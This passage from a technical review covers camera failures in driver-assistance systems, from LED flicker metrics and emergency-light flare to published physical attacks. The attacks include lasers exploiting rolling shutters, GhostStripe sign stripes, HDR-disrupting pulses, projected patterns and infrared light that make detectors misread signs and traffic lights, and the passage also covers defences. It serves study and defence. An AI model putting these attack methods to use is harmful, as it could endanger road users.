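The *flicker detection index* (FDI) exposes that failure. It is the probability that the lamp stands out from the background, or "off", level by at least a chosen contrast τ:

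$$\text{FDI} = \text{Prob}\left(\frac{X_{\text{meas}}-X_{\text{ref,off}}}{X_{\text{ref,off}}} \ge \tau\right)$$

A lamp that is dark in every frame scores 0, the worst result. The 90 Hz lamp in the earlier example would score at most 0.19. But a headlamp that pulses between half and full brightness can stand out in every frame and score a perfect 1.

The *modulation mitigation probability* (MMP) is stricter. It is the probability that the recorded brightness lies within a tolerance δ of the level it should have:

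$$\text{MMP} = \text{Prob}\left((1-\delta)X_{\text{ref,on}} \le X_{\text{meas}} \le (1+\delta)X_{\text{ref,on}}\right)$$

The simulation covered 24 configurations, combining four lamp frequencies (70, 89, 241 and 415 Hz), three duty cycles (10%, 50% and 90%) and two exposure times (5 and 11 ms), with a 10% threshold for both FDI and MMP. FMI and FDI behaved largely as expected, with the longer exposure reducing the modulation and making the lamps easier to distinguish from the background. Unexpectedly, FMI was highest at a duty cycle of 50%. At 10%, the lamp adds little light to any exposure, and at 90%, exposures rarely coincide with the off part of the cycle.

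The definition of MMP was flawed. Wittpahl and colleagues set the reference to the brightness of a lamp that stays fully on, or 8.25 units for an 11 ms exposure. A 70 Hz lamp with a 10% duty cycle is on for only 1.4 ms of that time, so the camera records at most about 3.5 units, even with the background light included. No exposure can come within 10% of the reference, and the lamp scores zero however well the camera works. They give this explanation in their discussion, but it conflicts with their results, which show a score of 1.0 for every lamp at 11 ms. Either way, MMP would be useless because it would give every camera the same score.

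The lamp's average brightness seems a better reference, since that is roughly what a person sees. With that reference, the calculated score for the same lamp and exposure would be about 0.8. It would fall short of 1 because some exposures miss most or all of a flash, the kind of failure MMP should detect.

The finished standard, IEEE Std 2020-2024, appeared on 21 March 2025. IEEE describes it as a suite of objective tests for the image quality of automotive cameras. Imatest's *IEEE 2020-2024 standard* lists flicker among the standard's seven performance indicators, which also include noise, flare and dynamic range. According to Image Engineering's *IEEE-2020*, the standard adopted MMP to measure flicker. In its guide to flicker, the company calls MMP the standard's main measure of how a camera responds to flickering light. Engineers from Imatest and Image Engineering helped to develop the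 standard.

Image Engineering still defines MMP in terms of a "reference expected light level", so an MMP score means little unless the tester states how that level was chosen. The company uses FMI for reflectance flicker, and both FMI and FDI for lamps in view. That combination seems sensible, because MMP alone cannot distinguish a lamp that vanished from one that was too dim.

### Cameras that reduce flicker

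Most cameras with "LED flicker mitigation" rely on the long exposure of about 11 ms described earlier, even though it causes motion blur and can saturate the image in daylight. It collects eleven times as much light as a 1 ms exposure. A darker lens would prevent saturation by day but leave the camera with too little light at night.

Qu and colleagues describe camera systems that lengthen the exposure only when a circuit detects flicker, which limits the blur to scenes with flickering lamps. But city streets at night have many such lamps, and cameras there also have to detect pedestrians in poor light.

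Temporal HDR, which merges several exposures, can make flicker worse. The software usually takes bright areas, such as a lit traffic signal, from the shortest exposure because the longer ones saturate there. The shortest exposure is also the most likely to miss the signal's flash. Wittpahl and colleagues note that most automotive HDR sensors combine several exposures with other techniques, but their simulation did not include HDR. Its encouraging results for an 11 ms exposure therefore may not apply to many cameras now on the road.

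*Split-pixel* sensors address this conflict. Each pixel contains a large light-sensitive area and a small one. The small area fills slowly, so it can collect light for a whole lamp cycle in daylight without saturating. The large area records the darker parts of the scene, and the camera merges the two readings into one picture.

This design has drawbacks. The small area takes up space that could have collected light for the large one, which matters at night, and its readings are noisier because it receives less light. If the two areas use different exposure times, a moving object blurs more in one reading than in the other, and the merged picture can show false edges or colours around it. The merging software also has to use the long exposure wherever there is a lamp, because the flicker returns if it uses a short one.

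Event cameras record changes in brightness as they happen instead of taking whole frames. Their fine timing lets software recognise a regular flicker and filter it out. Qu and colleagues name high cost, limited availability and complex calibration as obstacles to using event cameras in consumer products.

### The 200 Hz minimum that the US manual dropped

Lamps that flicker faster would help many cameras, including those already on the road. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) could require them for signs and signals through the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), the national standard for traffic control on public roads. The agency published a proposal for the manual's 11th edition in December 2020. ATSSA's *Stakeholder engagement meeting to discuss the LED flicker rate safety issue*, an announcement by a road-safety trade association, reports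 that experts suggested rates above 200 Hz as a possible starting point and that the proposed manual included this recommendation.

AASHTO saw a risk in setting the switching rate too early. Nobody had studied whether faster switching would conflict with federal limits on radio interference. Electronic signs are expensive and can last more than 20 years, so a wrong choice would be costly to correct. But AASHTO also warned against delay, because agencies would keep buying signs with different rates.

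A 200 Hz minimum would have only partly solved the problem. At a duty cycle of 10%, it would have raised the share of 1 ms exposures that catch any light from 19% to 30%, so a lit sign would still look dark in most frames. It would have helped cameras that already use long exposures more, because they could guarantee catching a flash with a 5 ms exposure instead of an 11 ms one, which would cut motion blur by more than half.

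The final edition dropped the minimum. FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023), the rule that adopted the 11th edition, reports that some commenters had questioned the need to prescribe a refresh rate, FHWA's term for the flicker rate of LED signs. FHWA deleted the specifications and kept only the advice that road agencies should consider the rate, so that agencies could choose whatever suited driving systems as the technology advanced. A first revision, issued in March 2026, made technical corrections, according to FHWA's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways*.

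Wisconsin DOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles*, the state's version of the relevant part of the manual, applies the advice to both electronic signs and LED traffic signals but gives no rate for either. The advice is optional, since it addresses only agencies that want to make their roads more suitable for automated vehicles. An agency that follows it has to find out for itself what rate to ask a sign maker for, even though cars cross state lines and encounter signs from many agencies.

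The same part of the manual requires any machine-readable graphics that an agency adds to a sign to be invisible to the human eye and not make the sign harder to read. FHWA introduced this rule after commenters worried that visible graphics would interfere with drivers' reading. The rule also makes any such graphic a hidden input channel by design. A driver or road inspector would not notice a damaged or incorrect graphic without equipment that can read it.

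### Emergency lights and falling confidence

Flashing that people can see may also cause unexpected failures. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied emergency lights because of 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles. A person can easily see a police car with its lights on. In a camera, some of the bright light scatters inside the lens and spreads over the picture as *flare*, which changes the colours that the camera records for the car. Unlike the problem caused by PWM flicker, this one does not depend on aliasing.

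Feldman and colleagues used the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems to film cars fitted with emergency lights. Two of the systems were built into cars, a Tesla Model 3 and a model from an unnamed "manufacturer C". The other five were off-the-shelf products from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. They then ran the recordings through four detectors, YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, all trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes.

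In one test, the Tesla's front camera recorded a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with its red and blue lights off and 15 seconds with them on. Detector confidence stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, sometimes falling below 0.4 for YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In the most striking pair of frames, SSD's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on, low enough for a system with any ordinary threshold to ignore the car. The full recordings give a better idea of typical scores than these two frames do.

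The timing of the swings is good evidence that the lights caused them. In recordings from the AZDOME camera, the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell at about 1.3 Hz. Feldman and colleagues measured the same frequency with a light sensor pointed at the same emergency lights. Neither signal contained this rhythm when the lights were off.

The size of the effect depended on the lights. Feldman and colleagues tested 14 flashing patterns, seven from a blue unit and seven from a red and blue one. In their example for the blue unit, Faster R-CNN still found the car in 90% of frames at a confidence threshold of 0.9. For the red and blue unit, about 20% of the detector's confidence scores were below 0.4. A carmaker that tested only one kind of emergency light could conclude that its detector had no problem.

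Darkness made the scores less stable. The researchers placed a phone camera five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta and filmed it ten times, 15 minutes apart, as daylight faded. With the lights flashing, the lowest confidence from Faster R-CNN was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. A threshold of 0.5 would still have kept the car in both cases, though by a smaller margin in the dark.

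Many driving systems pass detections to a *tracker*, software that links sightings of the same object from frame to frame. Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to Faster R-CNN, but none made up for the lost detections. They also found that existing methods for removing flare made pictures look better but did not significantly improve detection, and were too slow for driving.

Their own remedy, called Caracetamol, runs in parallel with the original detector. One neural network removes the flare from each frame and passes the result to a copy of the detector further trained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights. The original detector still receives the unaltered frame, so the system keeps everything it would have found before. A final step combines the two sets of detections. With YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, average confidence in detecting cars rose by 0.20, the lower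 bound rose by 0.33, and the range of fluctuation narrowed by 0.33. The system processed 30 to 50 frames per second, which is fast enough for a car.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. The test videos came from YouTube, and the flare-removal network was trained partly on about 1,000 images from the same collection. Feldman and colleagues also compared remedies using only measures based on confidence scores, and a remedy that raises the scores of real cars could also raise those of false detections.

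The experiments show that flare in footage from a Tesla camera can make several widely used detectors unreliable, but they do not establish why the Teslas crashed. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, and they warn that the accidents may have had other technical causes. Tesla may have trained its software on many night scenes with emergency lights, which COCO was not designed to provide. Investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause of the crashes.

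When the researchers reported their findings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, it replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances. In a later letter to developers of driverless vehicles, dated 8 July, NHTSA (2026) reported a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and asked developers to focus on fixing it.

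The letter gives no technical cause. Traffic cones and smoke produce no lens flare, so the list suggests a wider difficulty with emergency scenes, and camera problems may be one part of it. Many driverless vehicles also carry radar and laser sensors, which camera flare would not affect. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency named neither the companies nor the incidents. Outside researchers therefore have no recordings to check for the swings in confidence that Feldman and colleagues measured.

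## Modulated light aimed at a camera's timing

Since 2020, security researchers have shown that an attacker can deliberately cause the kind of errors that flickering lamps cause by accident. The attacker varies a light quickly enough that different rows or exposures of an image record it differently. Most of these attacks exploit the rolling shutter, and one recent attack exploits temporal HDR.

### Stripes on a coffee mug

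Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit a coffee mug with LEDs whose colour and brightness changed too fast for people to notice. In a smartphone's picture, translucent coloured stripes crossed the mug, and a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, misclassified the picture as "perfume".

The attack was *targeted*, meaning that the researchers decided in advance which wrong label they wanted the classifier to give. At an exposure time of 1/2000 of a second, the classifier labeled the mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken from different positions. At 1/750 of a second, it did so in 72% of 194 photographs. It labeled the mug correctly in all the comparison photographs taken without the attack.

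Longer exposures and bright surroundings weakened the stripes, as they weaken the bands from ordinary lamps. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

The stripes also limited which wrong labels an attacker could choose. Each stripe has a single colour and runs across the whole picture, so an attacker cannot draw a shape with them. Sayles and colleagues therefore picked labels that the classifier already tended to give to striped pictures. Success still varied widely. In simulation, the classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 99% of trials, but it labelled a rifle "binoculars" in only 35%.

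The researchers didn't need to touch the phone, but they controlled the light, knew the camera's settings and used the classifier's internal calculations to design the attack. They suggest that someone could hack a smart bulb to hide from a home security camera or fool a doorbell's face recognition. A dim room would help the attacker, who could buy the same model of camera to prepare. But in the experiments the classifier labeled still photographs of objects, so the results are only indirect evidence about faces or video.

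### Lasers aimed at the lens

An attacker cannot light a whole street with a lamp in daylight. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) instead pointed a rapidly switched laser at the camera's lens, which put bright bands across everything in the picture. They had to aim the laser along a clear line of sight, but they needed no access to the camera, its footage or its software. The bands land at unpredictable heights, so an attacker cannot use them to single out one object.

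The researchers placed a printed picture of a busy junction in front of eight cameras, including a webcam, several home security cameras and an iPhone 7. The laser produced bands on all seven cameras with a rolling shutter, but none on the eighth, whose *global shutter* exposes all rows at the same time.

To measure the effect on detectors, Köhler and colleagues recorded bands with one surveillance camera and overlaid them on frames from driving and surveillance videos, producing about 7 million altered frames. They counted an object as hidden if the detector found it in the original frame but placed no closely overlapping box there in the altered one. According to the abstract, the attack hid up to 75% of objects, but the detailed results go as high as 90% for the SSD detector and 65% for Faster R-CNN. These figures are estimates, because the overlays leave out any change a real camera might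 make to its exposure or focus when a laser hits it.

The researchers used a driving simulator to better gauge the possible consequences. They added the bands to the images that Pylot, an open-source driving program, received as a pedestrian or cyclist crossed the simulated road. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Scenario and detector | Without bands | With bands |
|---|---|---|
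| Pedestrian, SSD | 5% | 67% |
| Pedestrian, Faster R-CNN | 5% | 47% |
| Cyclist, SSD | 15% | 65% |
| Cyclist, Faster R-CNN | 0% | 97% |

Faster R-CNN missed fewer objects overall but did far worse with the cyclist, so the share of objects a detector misses is a poor guide to how often a car will crash. The simulated car used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, only to work out its own position. A car that also used lidar to find obstacles might have braked in time.

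Köhler and colleagues call their attack stealthy, meaning that software has trouble detecting it. A simple check for sudden changes between frames caught every attack that blinded the camera with light. In the least favourable case, with no false alarms allowed, it caught only 6.55% of the attacks that produced bands. A person watching the footage would see the bands immediately, and someone near the camera might see the laser light on its lens. The attack goes unnoticed mainly because often nobody is watching the footage from an automated system.

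In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a laser to change the colour of a traffic light as it appears to a car's camera. A driver at the junction sees a red lamp, while the camera records a green stripe across it. The researchers focused on changing the colour because hiding the light would be less dangerous. The car's map may show a traffic light at the junction, and the car can slow down if it doesn't detect one.

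Yan and colleagues tested two open-source recognition systems, including the one in Baidu's Apollo driving platform, and five cameras, including one used on Tesla vehicles. Their highest success rates were 30% for making red register as green and 86.25% for making green register as red. The first error is more dangerous because a car that mistakes red for green may drive into crossing traffic, while one that mistakes green for red may stop suddenly or block the road.

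Success rates were lower in a simulation on 498 traffic lights from ordinary driving photographs. Even with the best laser settings for each light, only 18.2% of the red lights were recognized as green and 34.4% of the green ones as red. In a test with Apollo, a red laser changed the recognized color from green to red over a continuous range of strengths, while a green laser changed it from red to green only at scattered strengths with no clear pattern. Results also depended on the beam's angle and the background, so an attack that worked at one junction might fail at another.

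The laser also worked from more than 40 metres away against a moving vehicle, and the effect lasted across consecutive frames. Yan and colleagues conclude that the attack might make a self-driving car run a red light or make an emergency stop. The attacker needs no access to the car, but must aim a narrow beam at the lens and would probably prepare with the same model of camera and pictures of the chosen traffic light.

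### Errors that persist from frame to frame

A single misread frame rarely changes what a car does, because a camera takes about 30 frames per second and driving software can combine the results before it acts. Apollo, for example, uses 1.5 seconds of video, or about 45 frames, to read a traffic light. If a sign appears to change from "stop" to "no entry" to "priority road" within a second, the software can treat this as a fault and hand control to the driver or stop safely. To cause a wrong decision, an attacker generally has to produce the same misreading during most of the car's approach.

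This is difficult because the stripes drift up or down the picture unless the lamp's cycle matches the camera's frame rate. The sign also moves and grows in the picture as the car approaches, so even stripes that stay still fall on different parts of the sign.

The flickering lamp that Guo and colleagues aimed at a traffic sign in 2024 was part of GhostStripe, a system designed to overcome both problems. *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an extended study, describes two versions. Both track the approaching car from the roadside and adjust the lamp as the car moves. The simpler version requires no contact with the car, but it is untargeted, so the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the sign receives. The targeted version needs a sensor on the power wire of the car's camera to detect when each frame begins. The researchers suggest that a dishonest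 mechanic could fit the sensor during maintenance.

Both versions also rely on the camera's specifications and a copy of the sign-reading model. The attack is easier to prepare if the attacker knows the model's internal details, but a copy they can run but not inspect is often enough.

The researchers drove a car past a stop sign on a real road in daytime, at about 10 km/h, filming with the main camera from Apollo's reference design. They then ran the sign-reading software on the video. In their best runs, the software gave the same wrong label in 94% of frames with the untargeted version. With the targeted version, it labeled the sign "priority road", which tells drivers that they have the right of way, in 97% of frames.

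The averages were lower. The untargeted version made the software misread 81.5% of frames when the researchers knew the model's internal details and 73.4% when they could only run it. The most common wrong label appeared in only about half of all frames. The targeted version produced the label "priority road" in 83.2% of frames when they knew the internal details and 82.4% when they didn't.

These results depended heavily on timing. Similar stripes without GhostStripe's timing control caused errors in 54.5% of frames, but the most common wrong label appeared in only 22.4%. That attack would work poorly against software that waits for a consistent label.

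Guo and colleagues also tested how often software that looks for inconsistent labels would miss their attack. When the software raised false alarms in fewer than 0.2% of normal sequences, it missed the targeted version in 73.3% of runs. Making it more sensitive reduced this to about 30% at a false alarm rate of 5.3%, and to 13.4% at a false alarm rate of 19.5%. The untargeted version was easier to catch, and the software missed it in 27.8% of runs at a false alarm rate of 1%. A consistency check therefore helps, but one sensitive enough to stop most targeted attacks would interrupt many normal journeys.

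The targeted version of the attack also failed at every distance in the laboratory when the camera's exposure was 1/250 of a second. Stronger surrounding light weakened the stripes, and direct sunlight on the sign would probably overwhelm the lamp. In bright conditions, reflective signs were harder to attack from a distance than matt ones, and road signs are usually reflective.

In stationary tests where the researchers could only run the model, the untargeted version made the software misread a stop sign in 81.9% of frames but never made it misread a yield sign, probably because of the yield sign's distinctive triangular shape. Both versions, especially the targeted one, succeeded less often when the researchers tried the recorded images on a classifier they had not prepared for.

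Guo and colleagues tested speeds up to 30 km/h and saw no clear effect of speed, but cars often pass signs much faster. A person drove the car, and no driving software acted on the wrong labels. The researchers say they could not test whether the errors would cause an accident because they know of no public driving program that responds to signs detected on the road, as opposed to traffic lights.

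### Defences against stripes

A global shutter removes the cause of the stripes. The experiment by Köhler and colleagues supports this, though it included only one such camera. The extra light still reaches the sensor, so a strong laser could blind the camera. A flickering lamp could also make some frames brighter overall than others. Global-shutter sensors generally cost more, and replacing the cameras in existing cars would cost even more.

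Another option is to keep the rolling shutter but expose the rows in a random order, which would scatter the rows that recorded the same flash across the picture instead of grouping them in a stripe. Guo and colleagues discuss this but did not test it. It would require new sensor hardware, and the scattered rows could still disturb a classifier. Moving objects could also have ragged edges, because neighbouring rows would record them at quite different times. Yan and colleagues also propose redesigning the rolling shutter.

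Some car cameras use 11 ms exposures to reduce flicker. The targeted version of GhostStripe failed at 4 ms (1/250 of a second), so these longer exposures should also offer some protection against stripes. They have the same drawbacks as before, and temporal HDR could undo the benefit.

Software can protect existing cameras. Köhler and colleagues added a small neural network to the early layers of several object detectors to recognise bands. The network classified between 98.8% and 99.6% of 3,560 test frames correctly and added almost no processing time. But it might do less well on real attacks or other cameras, because all the bands came from one model of camera and the researchers had overlaid them digitally.

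In a later experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a neural network to detect attacks using artificial stripes. It caught every attacked image in a test on similar artificial stripes, but only 73.8% of those from their road tests. A simpler method, which looks for colour changes that line up with the camera's rows, caught 95.9% of the attacked road images and raised false alarms on 1.5% of clean ones.

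They used the simpler method in GhostBuster, their defence against GhostStripe. When GhostBuster finds stripes on a sign, a second neural network tries to restore the sign's normal appearance before the classifier identifies it. After restoration, the classifier correctly identified 70.8% of the real images it had previously misidentified. It also identified every clean image correctly after the same processing, so an occasional false alarm should do little harm if the car responds only by restoring the image.

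The results were less impressive over whole drives. With GhostBuster running, the classifier made no errors in 5.8% of the trials and misread less than 20% of frames in 52.9%. Detection and restoration together took an average of 24.4 ms on a type of computer used in autonomous vehicles, less than the 33 ms between frames.

GhostBuster may be more useful as an alarm than as a repair tool. The test camera captured the whole sign over a distance of 22 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about 1.6 seconds, or roughly 47 frames. The detector catches 95.9% of altered images, so it has many chances to detect an attack in that time. But if errors in different frames were independent, its 1.5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm at about half of all clean signs. A car should therefore wait for alarms in several frames before alerting the driver.

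Ordinary flickering lamps could also trigger the detector. This may be uncommon, since Guo and colleagues surveyed an urban area and saw no stripes from street lamps on traffic signs. If it does happen, restoring the sign's image could still help.

Cars can also check a camera's images against those from other cameras or against a map. A lamp timed for one camera usually has little effect on another with different specifications. But when two cameras disagree, the software must select one. Apollo uses its telephoto camera first for traffic lights and keeps a wide-angle camera as a backup. In laboratory tests, GhostStripe worked better against cameras with longer lenses, so the telephoto camera could be the more vulnerable one. A detailed map can list the signs on a road, but it may miss temporary signs at roadworks.

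### Pulses that disrupt temporal HDR

The exposures that temporal HDR merges can differ greatly in length. One commercial sensor, for example, takes exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 ms. To compare them, the software divides each recorded value *I* by its exposure time *T*, which gives an estimate of the scene's brightness. In one common method, it then takes a weighted average of these estimates:

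$$\hat E=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,I_j/T_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *w* is the weight that the software gives each exposure. If the light stays the same, all the estimates should roughly agree. If a pulse of light adds an average brightness *E*<sub>f</sub> to exposure *k* alone, the result becomes

$$\hat E'=\hat E+\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}\,E_f$$

Suppose a spot has a brightness of 1, and the software averages three exposures equally. If a pulse of light raises the estimate from one of them to 10, the average becomes (1 + 1 + 10) ÷ 3 = 4. The software then compresses the range of brightness to fit a screen. If it darkens the whole picture to make room for the false brightness, the extra light can leave other parts of the scene so dark that they almost disappear.

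Software may also discard an exposure that the pulse has saturated. In a dark scene, the remaining exposures may be too short to show much.

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested whether pulsed light could cause such failures in real cameras. Their attack, FLASH, requires a clear line of sight and a sufficiently strong lamp aimed roughly at the camera, but no contact with the camera or knowledge of how its software merges exposures.

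The study covered eight camera platforms, seven of them indoors in low light, with the lamp two metres away and pointing straight at the camera. The researchers compared the pulses with no added light, steady light of matching brightness, and light flashing at random rates. The last two matter because any bright lamp can disturb a camera. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker with the pulses than in the comparison recording.

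| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (without HDR) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% |

The iPhone's 50.0% overstates the importance of the timing, since the figure fell by half when the comparison light was also flashing. The Wyze security camera gives stronger evidence. Steady light and random flashing made its picture much brighter, but the pulses made it slightly darker than with no added light. The camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, as it would in the dark, in all ten trials with the pulses, but in none of the ten with steady light or the ten with random flashing.

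Other cameras responded differently. The Kodak and the Raspberry Pi AI Camera produced much brighter pictures under modulated light than under steady light. The onn camera's picture changed little overall, but the contrast between a test target and its background fell by 48.8%.

The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera complicates the explanation. It took single exposures without HDR, yet 27.0% of its frames lost at least half the brightness they had under steady light, a higher rate than for four of the other six cameras. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that strong pulsed light can also disturb cameras without HDR. The most extreme darkening occurred in cameras that use HDR or similar processing, but the researchers could not see the separate exposures inside the commercial cameras, so the results fit their explanation but do not prove it for each camera.

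A bystander would see a bright lamp pointed at the camera but might not notice it pulsing. The pulses came faster than the usual flicker fusion threshold, so a person would probably see them only as a phantom array, if at all.

The eighth platform was the comma 3X, a camera device that runs OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The researchers put it in a parked car outdoors, with the lamp three metres in front of the camera. OpenPilot displayed a green path when nothing was in the way, and a red, blocked path when an object was in front of the car and the lamp was off. When the lamp pulsed, OpenPilot displayed neither path.

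In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0% of frames, and the cone's contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, and the pedestrian's contrast with the background increased, though glare obscured parts of the scene.

This test is weaker evidence about timing than the indoor ones, because the comparison was with the lamp switched off. A steady lamp three metres from the camera might also have made the displayed path disappear. A dark horizontal band crossed the picture in some recordings, so the rolling shutter may also have contributed. Domeke and colleagues did not observe OpenPilot's internal decisions, and they do not claim that it failed to detect the objects or would have driven into them.

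Distance and surrounding light limited the attack. In simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about ten metres, and in daylight it changed the picture's brightness by less than about 8% even at the closest distances. Tests on the iPhone and the Raspberry Pi Module 3 also showed much smaller changes in brighter rooms. The attack therefore seems to threaten mainly cameras that work in the dark at close range, such as those guarding a door. A car's radar and lidar could still detect obstacles, but they cannot read a sign or the colour of a traffic light.

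As a defence, Domeke and colleagues propose checking the exposures before merging them. Their software compares each exposure's brightness with that of a clean or recent reference and leaves out any exposure that differs too much. In a controlled test, it found the altered exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The typical error in the final picture's brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

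The test was much simpler than a real attack. It used sets of three exposures built from simulated night scenes, always altered only the longest one, and did not include pulses that affected several exposures. A sudden harmless change, such as a room light coming on, might also make the software reject a good exposure. Leaving out the longest exposure removes much of the detail in dark areas. The experimental program added about 109 ms per picture, longer than three frames at 30 frames per second, though a version built into a camera could be faster.

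Small random changes in exposure timing might make the pulses harder to exploit, but the researchers have not tested this. They do not expect the attack to carry over directly to split-pixel sensors, which record bright and dark areas at the same time.

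## Projected images and infrared light

Steady light can also cause camera errors. A projector can add a false object to a scene or change how a real one looks, and an infrared lamp can do the same with light people cannot see.

### Projections in visible light

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected images onto roads or flashed them on billboards too briefly for drivers to notice, and commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) reacted to them. A camera that takes 30 frames per second records an image lasting a fifth of a second in six frames, and the software processes all six. A driver may be checking a mirror at that moment, or may see the flash without making out the image.

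Nassi and colleagues proposed checking an object's depth and context. A pedestrian projected onto the road is flat, and no road agency would put a stop sign in the middle of an advertisement. Such a check would probably help less against a projection onto a real sign, because the sign has the right shape and stands in the right place.

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected coloured patterns onto a real stop sign to keep software from recognising it. A sticker would affect every passing car until someone removed it, but an attacker can switch a projection on for one car and leave no trace.

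The projections worked well in dim light but much less well in brighter light. The table shows the share of video frames in which software missed the stop sign in indoor tests. Lux measures the light falling on a surface. On a clear day, the level is roughly 400 lux at sunrise or sunset, and on a sunny day it can be about 18,000.

| Model | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (detector) | 100.0% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
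| Mask R-CNN (detector) | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| LISA-CNN (sign classifier) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.5% |
| GTSRB-CNN (sign classifier) | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |

Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised the stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, which a pattern on the face of the sign does not change. This made it more robust to such patterns, but it took about 14 times as long as YOLOv3 to process an image.

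The researchers also drove a car towards the sign on a private road shortly before sunset, at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on. Both classifiers failed to recognise the sign throughout the approach, and both detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. The researchers reused projections from the indoor experiment, so an attacker could prepare them in advance.

Some projections also fooled a system that the researchers could not inspect, Google's commercial image-recognition service. They tested it with the patterns prepared for YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN. At 120 lux, the service missed the stop sign in every frame they submitted. At 600 lux, it missed the sign in 24% of frames with the YOLOv3 patterns and 17% with the Mask R-CNN patterns. The researchers submitted one frame per second of video and used only frames from within six metres, because the service often missed even an unaltered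 sign from farther away.

SentiNet, an existing defence, looks for small areas of an image that have an unusually strong influence on the model's answer. It missed more than 93% of the altered frames in every test, because the projections covered the whole sign. Adversarial training, which adds altered images to a model's training data, worked much better. At 120 lux, it cut the share of missed signs from almost 100% to 20.2% for GTSRB-CNN and 0.1% for LISA-CNN, and lowered each model's accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point. But Lovisotto and colleagues tested the retrained models on projections prepared for the original ones, so an attacker who prepared new projections might do better.

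Unlike infrared light, these projected patterns are visible to anyone who looks at the sign. They go unnoticed only if nobody looks, or if the person looking does not connect them with the car's behaviour. This difference affects how a tester can find the cause of a failure. A tester standing at the junction could find a projected pattern without any equipment, and could find a split-second image by stepping through a video frame by frame. An infrared pattern would show up only in footage from a camera that responds to infrared.

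### Why some car cameras record infrared

Some car cameras lack the filter that blocks near-infrared light in most cameras, because the extra light improves their pictures at night. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) says that a filter also adds cost and can make lane markings harder to detect.

Zimmer and colleagues name Tesla, Mobileye and Mercedes as companies that use cameras sensitive to near-infrared. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, also name the Tesla Model 3 but point out that manufacturers seldom disclose whether their cameras have filters, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many cars on the road have unfiltered cameras.

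In a camera without an infrared filter, infrared light adds to the colour readings and shows up as a false colour, usually purple or magenta and sometimes orange. When an infrared lamp lights a sign, the camera records a magenta patch that a driver looking at the sign can't see. Cars generally don't show drivers these pictures, as Sato and colleagues point out, so a misread sign could look like an ordinary malfunction.

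Sunlight contains near-infrared too. An unfiltered camera can therefore record colours that differ from what a person sees even when nobody is attacking it.

### Infrared attacks on cameras and signs

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See the Light*, attacked the cameras of autonomous vehicles with invisible light. According to Sato and colleagues, the attacker aims infrared light straight at the camera, which can create false objects and change the apparent colour of a traffic light. It can also disturb the software that maps the car's surroundings and works out its position. The attacker has to keep the light precisely on the moving car's camera, which is difficult in practice.

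Wang and colleagues propose a defence that checks for reflections on the road surface. A real street light also lights the road below it, so a lamp in the picture with no reflection on the road is suspicious. The software can also compare the colours of the lamps and their reflections. The defence does not help with traffic signs, which have no lamp of their own.

Sato and colleagues aimed an infrared laser at a traffic sign instead of at a car's camera. A sign stays still, so the attacker does not have to track a moving car with the laser. The camera records the reflection as a bright patch, which can make software misread the sign.

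The tests covered two types of sign-reading software and four cameras that respond to infrared. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases indoors, where everything was stationary, and in at least 80.5% of cases outdoors from a moving vehicle. The vehicle's top speed was only 13 km/h, so the outdoor result is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a car on a main road. The attack was untargeted, meaning it aimed to make the software misread a sign, but not as any particular other sign.

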